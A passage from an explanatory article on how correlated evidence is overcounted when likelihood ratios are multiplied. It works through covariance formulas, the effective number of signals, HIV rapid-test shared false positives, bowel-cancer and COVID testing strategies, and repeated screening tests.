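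Okkaoglu and colleagues recommend starting from knowledge of how the tests work rather than choosing a dependence structure from these checks alone. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence among infected people even when researchers are unsure that it exists. In their simulations, this reduced precision by at most 2% when the tests were independent. That result depends on researchers already knowing which tests are likely to be dependent, as Keddie's team did with the four antibody tests. Their most general model, which allowed for dependence among both infected and uninfected people, failed to produce reliable estimates in 3% to 13% of data sets. Researchers who don't know how their four tests work can't rely on the data to reveal which pair is dependent. They also can't include every possible pair in the model, because the data usually contain too little information to estimate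 them all.

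## How much does correlated evidence overcount?

Overcounting means giving correlated evidence the weight it would have if it were independent. A doctor who cannot tell whether two tests are dependent can still calculate how much a given amount of dependence would change the probability of illness. In the clinic example, two positive results from tests with 90% sensitivity and specificity raise that probability from 10% to 90% if the tests are conditionally independent. The 90% figure changes if the results are correlated among the ill or among the healthy.

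### The covariance term

Let s₁ and s₂ be the sensitivities of the two tests. Under conditional independence, both tests flag an ill patient with probability s₁ × s₂. Without that assumption, the probability needs one more term:

P(both positive | ill) = s₁ × s₂ + c

The extra term c is the covariance of the two results among ill patients. It measures how much more often the tests flag the same ill patient than independence predicts. Each test still flags the same share of ill patients overall, so if the tests agree on c more positives, each of them must have c fewer positives that the other lacks. The two tests must then also miss c more patients together:

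P(only the first positive | ill) = s₁ × (1 − s₂) − c

P(both negative | ill) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) + c

The same reasoning applies to healthy patients, with the false-positive rates f₁ and f₂ in place of the sensitivities and a separate covariance d. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* writes out the probabilities of all four pairs of results in this way. The likelihood ratio of two positive results is therefore

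(s₁ × s₂ + c) / (f₁ × f₂ + d)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of s₁ × (1 − s₁) × s₂ × (1 − s₂). In the clinic that root is 0.09 in both groups, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a covariance of 0.045. Both tests are then positive in 0.81 + 0.045 = 85.5% of ill patients and 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5% of healthy ones. Two positives multiply the odds by 85.5/5.5, or about 15.5, instead of 81, and the probability of illness reaches 63% instead of 90%.

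| Correlation in both groups | Two positives multiply the odds by | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 29.6 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 10.8 | 54% |
| 1 | 9 | 50% |

The last row is the earlier case of a test rerun on the same stored image. Most of the drop in the combined ratio happens at low correlations. A correlation of 0.1, which a small study would easily miss, already cuts the ratio almost in half.

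At a correlation of 0.5, the second test also flags 95% of the ill patients and 55% of the healthy patients whom the first test flagged. A second positive therefore multiplies the odds of illness by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. If the tests were independent, it would multiply them by 9.

The harm also depends on the prior. If half the patients are ill, two positives with a correlation of 0.5 give a 94% probability of illness, compared with 98.8% if the tests are treated as independent. The chance that the patient is healthy is then five times as high, at 6% rather than 1.2%.

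### Where the correlation lies

So far the correlation has been the same in both groups. If only ill patients have correlated results, perhaps because severe cases are easier to detect, the error almost disappears for two positives and becomes serious for two negatives.

| Group with a correlation of 0.5 | Two positives multiply the odds by | One positive and one negative | Two negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
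| Neither | 81 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Ill patients only | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.068 |
| Healthy patients only | 14.7 | 2 | 0.012 |
| Both | 15.5 | 1 | 0.064 |

When only ill patients' results are correlated, two positives count slightly more than they would under independence, and two negatives leave a 0.75% probability of illness instead of 0.14%. One positive and one negative (middle column) would cancel under independence, but here they halve the odds of illness because ill patients tend to get matching results.

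The asymmetry arises because the same covariance matters more when added to a small number. Adding 0.045 to 0.81 raises it by 6%, while adding 0.045 to 0.01 makes it five and a half times as large. Treating two positives as independent overcounts the evidence whenever the dependence raises their joint probability by a larger proportion among the healthy than among the ill. With accurate tests, double false positives are rare under independence, so even a small covariance makes them much more common. A clinic trying to confirm a disease therefore mainly needs to know how often both tests give a false positive for the same person, while a clinic trying to rule it out needs to know how often both miss the same patient.

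The covariance also cannot exceed the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two, because two tests cannot both flag more ill patients than the less sensitive one flags. In the clinic this limit is 0.09. If the correlation in each group can be anything from zero to its maximum, the likelihood ratio of two positives lies between 8.1 and 90. Assuming independence gives 81, which is near the top of that range, so the error is usually an overcount. The ratio is 8.1 if healthy patients always get the same result on both tests while ill patients get independent results. A second positive is then weak evidence of health, so the ratio is lower than the first test gives alone.

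Negative correlation makes independent updating undercount the evidence, and even a small correlation can have a large effect. If both tests give a healthy patient a false positive half as often as independence predicts, the correlation among healthy patients is only −0.06, but two positives multiply the odds by 162. If no healthy patient ever tests positive twice, two positives prove illness.

Treating repeated tests for bowel cancer as independent overcounts the evidence, as expected. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,309 patients with symptoms who each took a stool test for blood twice. The first test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90.1%, almost the same as in the clinic example. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 63 tested positive both times, but independence would predict about 11. Of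 the ten patients with cancer, eight tested positive both times, compared with about seven under independence.

From these counts, two positives multiply the odds of cancer by about 16.5, compared with about 85 if we multiply the two tests' separate likelihood ratios. If the tests were conditionally independent, the probability of cancer after two positives would be 40%, but only 8 of the 71 patients (11%) who tested positive twice had cancer. Ten cancers are too few to measure the sensitivity well, but even if all ten patients had tested positive twice, the combined ratio would have been only about 21.

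*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) describes an earlier analysis by Thompson of a criminal case with two pieces of evidence, an eyewitness's identification and a forensic scientist's match. The evidence against the defendant was strongest when the two were conditionally independent, and weaker if the scientist was more likely to incriminate the defendant after hearing about the eyewitness.

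In Mortera and Thompson's own example, multiplying the separate likelihood ratios undercounts the evidence instead. In a hypothetical murder case, modeled on a real one in California, the defendant says that a Samoan man was the killer, and the crime scene yields blood from an unknown person. Six DNA markers bear on whether that person was Samoan. The exact likelihood ratio for all six is about 302. Mortera and Thompson give 163 for the product of the separate ratios, although the six figures they list multiply to about 194. If the person was not Samoan, he could have been Hispanic, white or Black, and the markers are dependent because each one gives some information about which. All six markers are not common together in any of these groups, so the whole profile is rarer among non-Samoans than the product of the markers' average frequencies.

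### Bounds on the error

Forensic experts often report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the judge or jury, so an error in the ratio goes straight into the verdict. Silja Renooij, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, asked how large the errors behind such a ratio can become. Renooij, in *Evidence Evaluation*, defines the error as the true probability of all the evidence given a hypothesis, minus the product of the separate probabilities. For two pieces of evidence this is the covariance c, and she writes it as

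error = a × (1 − a) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here a is the probability of the first piece of evidence given the hypothesis. The probability of the second piece is b₁ if the first is present and b₂ if it is absent. In the clinic with a correlation of 0.5, the error among ill patients is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.045, as before. The product a × (1 − a) is largest when a is one half, and b₁ − b₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the error is at most 0.25 in either direction. If other evidence is independent of the pair, multiplying by its probability makes the error smaller.

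For more than two dependent pieces of evidence, Renooij relied on simulation. She generated 1,000 random sets of probabilities for each of ten patterns of dependence among two, three or four pieces. The largest error was 0.30, and the average for each pattern was between 0.02 and 0.06.

These errors are small, but they are errors in a probability, and a verdict depends on a ratio of two probabilities. The clinic's error of 0.045 is less than a fifth of the theoretical maximum, yet the ratio is five times too large. The ratio can be much further off when the evidence is rare. Suppose that one innocent person in 1,000 would have a particular fiber on their coat by chance, and that a second fiber comes from the same sweater, so anyone with one fiber also has the other. If a guilty person would certainly have both, the correct likelihood ratio is 1,000, but multiplying the ratios for the two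 fibers gives 1,000,000. The error in the probability that an innocent person has both is still less than 0.001. Renooij acknowledges that her random probabilities did not include extreme ones, which make forensic evidence strong.

She also proves that errors in the numerator and the denominator can offset each other, as they did in the earlier case of a pair of signals that was 1.5 times as common in both groups. They may not offset each other in a particular case.

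### The effective number of signals

Many signals can depend on one another in too many ways to list, but one simple case has an exact answer. Suppose there are n signals, each a measurement x with bell-shaped (normal) errors. Each signal has mean m if the hypothesis is true and −m if it is false, with variance v either way. Given the latent state, every pair of signals has the same correlation r.

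One signal alone adds 2mx/v to the log-odds. An observer who assumes independence adds up these amounts, and with S for the sum of the signals gets

naive change in log-odds = 2mS / v

To find the correct change, we can treat the sum as a single signal. The differences between the signals have the same distribution whether or not the hypothesis is true, and they are independent of the sum, so they add no evidence. The sum has an average of nm or −nm. Its variance is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, which comes to nv × [1 + (n − 1)r]. Putting these into the formula for one signal gives

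correct change in log-odds = 2mS / (v × [1 + (n − 1)r])

The naive change is too large by the factor 1 + (n − 1)r. Equivalently, the n signals carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of signals = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) reaches the same result for n forecasters whose log-odds have normal errors with correlation r. The weight of each forecast is multiplied by 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters start from a prior of 50% and report 70% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is 90%, higher than either report. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, it is 76%, because the second report adds little information to the first. Kahn also simulated ten forecasters with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The rule that assumes independence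 matched the best methods at zero correlation, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of forecasters rose.

| Number of signals | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
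| Ceiling | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

Ten signals with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. If each would double the odds on its own, an observer who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and moves from a prior of 10% to 99%. The correct factor is 2 to the power of 2.7, or 6.5, which gives 42%.

The last row of the table shows that the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many signals there are. To see why, we can split each signal's error into a part that all the signals share, with variance rv, and a private part, with variance (1 − r)v. Averaging n signals divides the variance of the private part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which examines false positives in research that uses generative AI, points out that with a correlation of 0.1 the effective number of trials is about ten whether a researcher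 runs 100 or 1,000.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many correlated judgments are needed to match a given number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, it takes 9 correlated judgments to match 5 independent ones and 81 to match 9. The ceiling is 10, which no number of correlated judgments can reach.

Survey statisticians have worked with this formula since the 1960s. According to the UN Statistics Division, Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the variance of an estimate from a complex sample divided by its variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For people interviewed in clusters, such as villages, Lynn and Gabler give his expression as 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a cluster. If a survey interviews 20 households in each of 50 villages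 and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 interviews are worth about 513 independent ones. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) showed that the formula, which Kish had proposed on intuition, has a basis in a statistical model and can serve as a conservative value. A survey can get past the ceiling by visiting more villages, but a doctor with one patient cannot, because every signal about that patient belongs to the same cluster.

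The same is true of someone who asks several experts one question. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to fewer independent ones, and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts from earlier studies, which range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At a correlation of 0.76, a panel of any size is worth at most 1.3 independent experts.

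Such figures need care because the formula uses the correlation between the experts' errors. Their opinions also agree because they all track the same truth, so a correlation between raw opinions can make a panel look more redundant than it is. Raw correlations do belong in a formula that Hogarth published in 1978, which Broomell and Budescu show to be essentially equivalent. It gives the factor by which averaging the judges raises the squared correlation between their estimate and the truth. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The factor for all 13 is 1.6, and adding more colleagues with the same correlation could not raise it above 1.7.

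### Where the simple formula stops

The formula is exact only for normal signals with equal correlations, so it is an approximation for yes-or-no tests. It counts two clinic tests with a correlation of 0.5 as 1.33 tests, so two positives would multiply the odds by 18.7, whereas the exact figure is 15.5. It also gives the same number whether the results are positive or negative, but the table of four cases above shows that correlation among ill patients alone can leave two positives at full strength and make two negatives much weaker.

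When the correlations differ from pair to pair, the effective number of signals is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of signals. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) uses this definition for price experiments in shops. If two of three signals have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the effective number is 2.05, with the correlated pair contributing 1.05 and the independent signal contributing 1. The simple formula, applied to the average correlation of 0.3, would give 1.9.

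Some researchers use "effective number" for a different quantity, calculated from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. *Designing Independent Variation* warns that when every pair of signals has the same correlation r, the formula for this quantity contains r² instead of r. For ten signals with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 5.5 instead of 2.7, so a reader who took it as a measure of evidence would overcount by a factor of about two.

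Both versions also treat the signals as equally informative. When they are not, a correlation can add information. Suppose one microphone records a faint voice over engine noise, and another, next to the engine, records only noise. The second recording alone gives no evidence about whether anyone spoke, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and an observer who multiplies ratios gains nothing from it. But if the noise in the two recordings has a correlation of 0.8, subtracting the right fraction of the second from the first removes 64% of the noise variance. The pair is then as informative as 2.8 recordings like the first with independent noise.

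## How should different test results be combined in diagnosis?

Doctors seldom know how strongly two findings are correlated, so they usually multiply the likelihood ratios published for each finding separately. Many use Fagan's nomogram, a chart on which they draw a straight line from the patient's current probability of disease through the likelihood ratio to read off the new probability.

In *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (2025), de Alencar, Helseth and colleagues apply this method to five earlier cases of chest pain. The latent state is whether a coronary artery is blocked and needs reopening at once. One patient, a woman in her early forties, turned out to have such a blockage. About 1.4% of women her age with chest pain do. Her pain spread to both arms (a likelihood ratio of 2.6) and was "typical" of heart disease (1.9), which raised the probability to 6.6%.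 Her electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, showed signs with a ratio of about 14, which raised the probability to 50%.

The team multiplies the likelihood ratios on the grounds that they are multiplicative, which is true only if the findings are conditionally independent. "Typical" is a doctor's overall judgment of the pain, probably based partly on its spreading to the arms. If it were based only on that, the two findings together would have a likelihood ratio of 2.6 rather than 4.9, and the final probability would be 34%. For a 75-year-old man, the team multiplied by 1.4 for a raised first measurement of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and later by 6.1 for a rise over several measurements. The first measurement is part of the series, so the team probably counted it twice. Without the 1.4, his final probability falls from 55% to 47%.

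Neither correction would change the treatment, because the probability would still exceed 10%, the threshold above which the team recommends examining the arteries. A correction would matter more for patients near that threshold, such as a 17-year-old whose estimated probability was 9.2%. Five teaching cases can't show whether the method is calibrated, and the team presents them only as a demonstration.

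### Two tests for the same antibody

Pain, an electrocardiogram and a blood test at least reflect different things, whereas two tests that detect the same molecule are much more likely to be wrong together. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, conditional independence is a reasonable assumption only if the tests detect different biological features, as a visual inspection of tissue and a test for genetic material do.

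Rapid HIV tests are a clear case of shared biology. Most contain proteins from the virus and show a line, called a "reactive" result, if antibodies in the patient's blood bind to them. Some people without HIV have antibodies that also bind to these proteins. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* (Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien, 2013) links this cross-reactivity to other infections, autoimmune disorders and immature immune responses. The same antibodies are still in the blood for a second test, so they can make it falsely reactive too.

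Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that Shanks and her colleagues worked with, discovered in 2004 that some patients in its HIV programs did not have HIV. In Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a confirmatory test later contradicted 34 of 330 diagnoses (10.3%) based on two reactive rapid tests. It contradicted 29 of 407 (7.1%) in an Ethiopian program and none of 43 in Burundi.

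The Bukavu program had tested 2,864 people in that period, so about 2,570 of them did not have HIV. If each rapid test had independently given 2% of these people a false positive, about one person would have had two false positives. Independent errors would have produced 34 double false positives only if each test had a false-positive rate of about 11.5%. Poor handling may explain some of the errors, but the problem persisted after the charity tightened its procedures. Before the change, 38 people in Bukavu had lived with a wrong diagnosis for an average of 477 days. One woman's husband divorced her, and she then married a man with HIV.

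### Two reactive tests or three

The World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 99% of positive HIV diagnoses to be correct. This share is the positive predictive value, which is the average posterior probability of infection among people with a positive diagnosis. According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, WHO introduced its testing strategies in 1997. Countries where at least 5% of adults had HIV could diagnose it after two consecutive reactive tests, and other countries needed three. As programs diagnosed more people, a smaller share of those still coming for a test had HIV, so in 2019 WHO recommended three tests everywhere.

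WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) gives the results of a model of 100,000 people tested:

| Share of people tested who have HIV | False positives, two tests | Predictive value, two tests | False positives, three tests | Predictive value, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.1 | 99.6% | 0.86 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45.4 | 99.1% | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47.4 | 95.4% | 0.95 | 99.9% |
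| 0.5% | 47.6 | 91.2% | 0.95 | 99.8% |

The third test adds little to the total cost because only people with two reactive results take it. At 1%, it raises the total from $365,198 to $366,830.

In every row, the third test removes 49 of every 50 false positives, as a test with 98% specificity would if its errors were independent of those of the first two. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, point out that the models behind the earlier guidelines assumed tests with no shared cross-reactivity. At 1% prevalence, the predictive value would stay above 99% as long as the third test repeated no more than about a fifth of the errors the first two had made together, and at 0.5% prevalence, no more than about a tenth. Both limits would be lower if the first two tests also shared errors, because the third test would then have more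 than 47 false positives to remove.

In HIV testing, WHO advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. The practice would be unjustified even if the tests were independent. Suppose three independent tests each have 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 1% of the people tested have HIV. Two reactive results and one non-reactive result multiply the odds of infection by 49.5 × 49.5 × 0.0102, or about 25, which leaves the probability of infection at 20%. Cross-reactivity makes a tiebreaker less reliable still, because cross-reacting antibodies react with some tests and not others, so the result is partly chance. In one study that WHO cites, 123 of 129 false diagnoses came from a tiebreaker.

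### How often the tests err together

Kosack's team measured shared errors directly. It collected samples at six testing centers in Guinea, Cameroon, Uganda, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a laboratory in Antwerp ran eight rapid tests on each one. More elaborate laboratory tests established that 1,474 samples came from people without HIV. Determine, the test most programs use first, was falsely reactive on 124 of them, and another test, Vikia, on 61. If the errors were independent, the expected number of samples on which both were wrong would be

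1,474 × (124 / 1,474) × (61 / 1,474) = 5.1

There were 46, so the correlation between the two tests among uninfected people was 0.50. The table compares Determine with each of the other seven tests.

| Second test | Its false reactions | Shared with Determine if independent | Actually shared | Share of Determine's errors it repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikia | 61 | 5.1 | 46 | 37% |
| Insti | 151 | 12.7 | 29 | 23% |
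| Genie Fast | 102 | 8.6 | 26 | 21% |
| First Response | 142 | 11.9 | 23 | 19% |
| Uni-Gold | 39 | 3.3 | 11 | 9% |
| SD Bioline | 43 | 3.6 | 9 | 7% |
| Stat-Pak | 10 | 0.8 | 6 | 5% |

Every test shared more errors with Determine than independence predicts. The last column gives the false-positive rate that the chain rule uses for a second test. If Vikia detects 99% of infected people, a reactive result after a reactive Determine multiplies the odds of infection by 0.99/0.37, or 2.7. Using its overall false-positive rate of 4.1% would give a factor of 24. Stat-Pak's factor also falls, from about 146 to 20, but Stat-Pak remains the best second test.

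The raw counts exaggerate how often such errors occur in practice, because the samples were not representative. The team wanted similar numbers of positive and negative samples from each site, although only 8% of clients at one center had tested positive. It also kept every sample with an inconclusive result. Uninfected people with false-positive or inconclusive results at the clinic were therefore much more likely to be included than other uninfected people.

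The figures also pool six sites, and differences in false-reaction rates between sites can make tests look correlated even when they are independent at each site. But pooling cannot explain the result for Vikia. Even if all the false reactions on both tests had come from the site with the fewest uninfected people (222), we would expect only 34 shared errors if the tests were independent there.

Kosack and colleagues then simulated complete testing algorithms, always with Determine first, and weighted the samples to correct for how they had been collected. Under the two-test strategy, the predictive value ranged from 75.8% to 100%. In Conakry, Guinea, it was 98.3% for algorithms combining Determine with Vikia, although each test had a specificity of at least 99% there. In Kitgum, Uganda, it was 92.7% with SD Bioline, which had a specificity of 98.6% there. The team could not tell whether that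 was due to something local or to chance.

Order mattered most in Arua, in Uganda, and Baraka, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where few tests were specific enough. Algorithms there reached or came close to 99% only with Stat-Pak as the second test, and all others stayed below 95%. Under this strategy, two reactive tests settle a positive diagnosis, and the third test only helps resolve disagreements. An excellent third test therefore can't correct an error that the first two share. Swapping the first two tests would not change which people react to both, but swapping the second and third does. Requiring three reactive results raised the range to between 98.7% and 100%, but up to 2.5% of results were inconclusive.

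*Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* (Patel, Ikpe and colleagues, 2022) reports on 204,930 people in a household survey, which avoids selecting people at clinics. Determine's specificity was 98.9%, much better than in Kosack's collection, but it was still falsely reactive for 2,303 people. Uni-Gold or a Stat-Pak tiebreaker was also reactive for 158 of them (7%), so about 5% of the survey's 2,958 positive diagnoses lacked confirmation.

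If Uni-Gold and Stat-Pak had each wrongly flagged 2% of the 2,303 people, independently of each other, there would have been about 91 such cases. That points to shared errors, but not conclusively. Of the 158 people, only 27 had clearly negative confirmatory results. The other 131 had indeterminate results, which the survey counted as negative. Tester mistakes may also have contributed, because the survey trained more than 500 people, some of whom had never used a rapid test.

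### Checking tests country by country

WHO now recommends that countries check for shared false reactions before they choose their HIV tests. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines such studies from 14 countries, done with WHO support between 2020 and 2023. Each country collected samples from people attending routine HIV testing and kept those that were negative on both a laboratory test and a rapid test. It then tried 4 to 13 candidate products on these samples, using two production lots of each. A reaction in either lot counted as a false reaction, and a false reaction counted as shared if two products reacted to the same sample.

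Of the 22 products, 16 had an overall false-reaction rate below 1%. Nine of the 14 countries had at least one shared false reaction. Three pairs of products shared errors in Mali but not in Zambia, so Accrombessi and colleagues conclude that one country's results can't be substituted for another's. Some of that variation may be chance, since each country had only 100 to 302 samples.

Of the 12 countries that already used rapid tests, 11 changed at least one product and six changed the first test. Shared errors were one reason for the changes, but four of the 11 had found none. Price, shelf life and ease of use also mattered.

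*Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests* (Awoh, Takou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single country, Cameroon, where 2.7% of people have HIV. The team tested 100 negative samples from Yaoundé with eight products. It obtained eight results for each product on each sample, and counted a false reaction if any of the eight was reactive. Four products had no false reactions, two had one, one had two and one had four. One sample reacted falsely with both the product that had four false reactions and one of the products that had only one.

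The study rejected the product with four errors, and the country moved from two tests to three. First Response is now the preferred first test, with a combined HIV and syphilis version for pregnant women, their partners and groups at high risk. One Step is the preferred second test. The working group also allowed OraQuick for the later steps because of its reputation for high specificity. The study did not measure whether OraQuick shares errors with the other tests, because it was not among the eight products.

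Panels this small can detect only frequent shared errors. In Cameroon, the four tests gave false reactions on four, two, one and one samples, so chance alone would produce an overlap in about one study in five, and the one shared sample is weak evidence of dependence. Finding no overlap is also weak evidence of independence. If two tests shared an error in one uninfected person in 200, a panel of 100 samples would miss it 61% of the time, and a panel of 230 would miss it 32% of the time. Yet at that error rate, if 1% of people tested have HIV, a third of those who react to both tests would be uninfected, and the third test would have to catch almost all of these errors. The panels can rule out bad combinations, but they can't confirm the predictive values in WHO's model.

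### When only some patients get the second test

In all these strategies, people take the second test only if the first is reactive, which Fanshawe and colleagues call conditional testing. This saves money, but researchers see the second test's results only in people whose first test was reactive. That is no problem for a doctor who uses the tests in the same order, since the chain rule requires the second test's accuracy in exactly that group, but the resulting figures may be wrong for other patients.

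In the bowel-cancer data discussed earlier, all 1,309 patients took the stool test twice. Among the 129 patients without cancer whose first test was positive, the second was negative in 66, a specificity of 51%. Among all 1,299 patients without cancer, the second test's specificity was 91%. Researchers who had repeated only the positive tests might have concluded that the second test was far less specific than the first, although it was the same test.

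Often the opposite information is missing, and researchers know each test's overall accuracy but not how the tests behave together. Fanshawe and colleagues suggest trying several plausible correlations. They illustrate this with a rule that refers a patient if either test is positive, which is meant to catch cancers that one test misses. In the notation used earlier, with c and d as the covariances among ill and healthy patients, its accuracy is

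sensitivity = s₁ + (1 − s₁) × s₂ − c

specificity = (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) + d

The team first calculated the results as if they knew only the first test's accuracy (90% sensitivity and 90% specificity), then compared them with the actual results of both tests.

| Correlation in both groups | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| 0.25 | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 85.6% |
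| 0.75 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| Actual results | 90.0% | 86.4% |

The actual correlations were 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the others. Assuming independence therefore predicted too many false alarms, about 245 instead of 177, but also a gain in sensitivity that did not occur. Repeating the test added 48 false alarms and found no additional cancer. With only ten cancers, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Still, the results agree in direction with the formulas, which imply that positive dependence reduces the benefit of a second test, whether it is meant to catch missed cases, as here, or to remove false positives, as with HIV.

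Partial verification, in which only patients with at least one positive test get the definitive examination, is a harder problem because nobody knows how many ill patients both tests missed. Fanshawe and colleagues describe methods that replace the missing information with an assumption about the dependence between the tests. One method assumes that a positive result on one test multiplies the chance of a positive result on the other by the same factor among ill and healthy patients. Another assumes that the odds ratio between the tests, a different measure of association, is the same in both groups.

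Suppose doctors had examined only the bowel-cancer patients with a positive test. The first assumption would imply that both tests had missed about 41 cancers, and the second would imply that they had missed none. Hospital records show one. The first assumption is far off because the factor among healthy patients is about 5.5. A factor that large is possible when 10% of a group test positive, but not when 90% do, so the assumption implies that the first test found only 18% of the cancers. The second assumption does better here, but its estimate is zero because no cancer patient tested negative first and positive second, and a single such patient would have changed it.

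### Relaxing independence in a COVID-19 model

Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, modeled a rapid antigen test, which detects viral protein, followed by a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. They assumed a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% for the antigen test, and 90% and 98% for PCR. Assuming independence, they compared two strategies.

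If PCR has to confirm positive antigen tests, the combined sensitivity is 63% and the specificity 99.94%. Among 100,000 people of whom 20% are infected, this finds 12,600 of the 20,000 cases with only 48 false positives and needs 16,400 PCR tests instead of 100,000. If PCR instead follows negative antigen tests, the sensitivity rises to 97% and the specificity falls to 95.06%.

Positive dependence would change these figures, and the model's inputs show how far they could move:

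| Strategy | Measure | Independent errors | Strongest possible positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm positives | Sensitivity | 63% | 70% |
| Confirm positives | Specificity | 99.94% | 98% |
| Confirm negatives | Sensitivity | 97% | 90% |
| Confirm negatives | Specificity | 95.06% | 97% |

Some dependence among infected people is likely, because both tests tend to miss infections with little virus. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the second strategy's sensitivity from 97% to 93%. With the strongest dependence, the strategy would miss 2,000 of the 20,000 cases instead of 600, as many as PCR alone would miss.

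False positives matter most when few people are infected, for example at a border. In the model's scenario of 50 cases among 100,000 travelers, confirming positives with a second test finds 32 cases and produces 60 false positives. If the two tests' errors had a correlation of only 0.1 among uninfected travelers, there would be about 300 false positives, and the predictive value would fall from about a third to a tenth. Since the tests detect different molecules, their errors may well be nearly independent, but a mislabeled or contaminated sample could affect both.

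The case for independence is weaker in the model's best-documented real use. Somalia had too few PCR machines, so its health ministry used the team's web application to compare pairs of antigen tests. The options were to combine SD Biosensor with Panbio or to repeat either brand. Users can enter a degree of dependence, but they need reliable data to choose one. Without such data, the default calculation treats a second strip of the same brand as independent of the first.

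## What does repeating a screening test add?

When a test misses an infected person, the obvious remedy is to test again. If s is the sensitivity of one test, and the results are independent among infected people, the probability that n tests all miss the same person is

P(all n miss | infected) = (1 − s)ⁿ

If misses are independent, a test with 60% sensitivity misses 40% of cases when used once, 16% when used twice and about 1% when used five times. These figures are right if each miss happens by chance, for example because a swab picked up too little material. But many misses have a cause that persists in the patient, such as an infection deep in the lungs that a nasal swab never reaches.

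Suppose a test always misses the same 30% of cases but detects the rest 86% of the time. Its overall sensitivity is still 60%, so a study that tests everyone once cannot distinguish it from the test above. Testing twice misses the undetectable 30% and about 2% of the others, or 31% of all cases, and more repeats cannot bring the total below 30%. The table also includes the earlier example of an infection, in which the test detects severe cases 90% of the time and mild cases 30% of the time.

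| Number of tests | Missed if independent | Missed if half the cases are mild | Missed if 30% are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 8.4% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 30% |

In all three columns, each infected person has a personal probability p of testing positive, and the share of cases that n tests miss is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all infected people. For two tests this works out as

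P(both miss | infected) = (1 − s)² + variance of p

The variance of p is the covariance c from the earlier formulas. It is zero only if every infected person is equally easy to detect. Lasting differences between patients therefore always make repeats less useful than the independence formula predicts, whether there are two tests or more.

Whether repeat tests are independent matters most for a patient with many negative results. If the probability of infection starts at 10% and the test never gives false positives, five independent negatives reduce it to 0.1%. If the test always misses 30% of infections, the probability is 3.4% after two negatives and still 3.2% after five.

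### Repeating a COVID-19 test every two days

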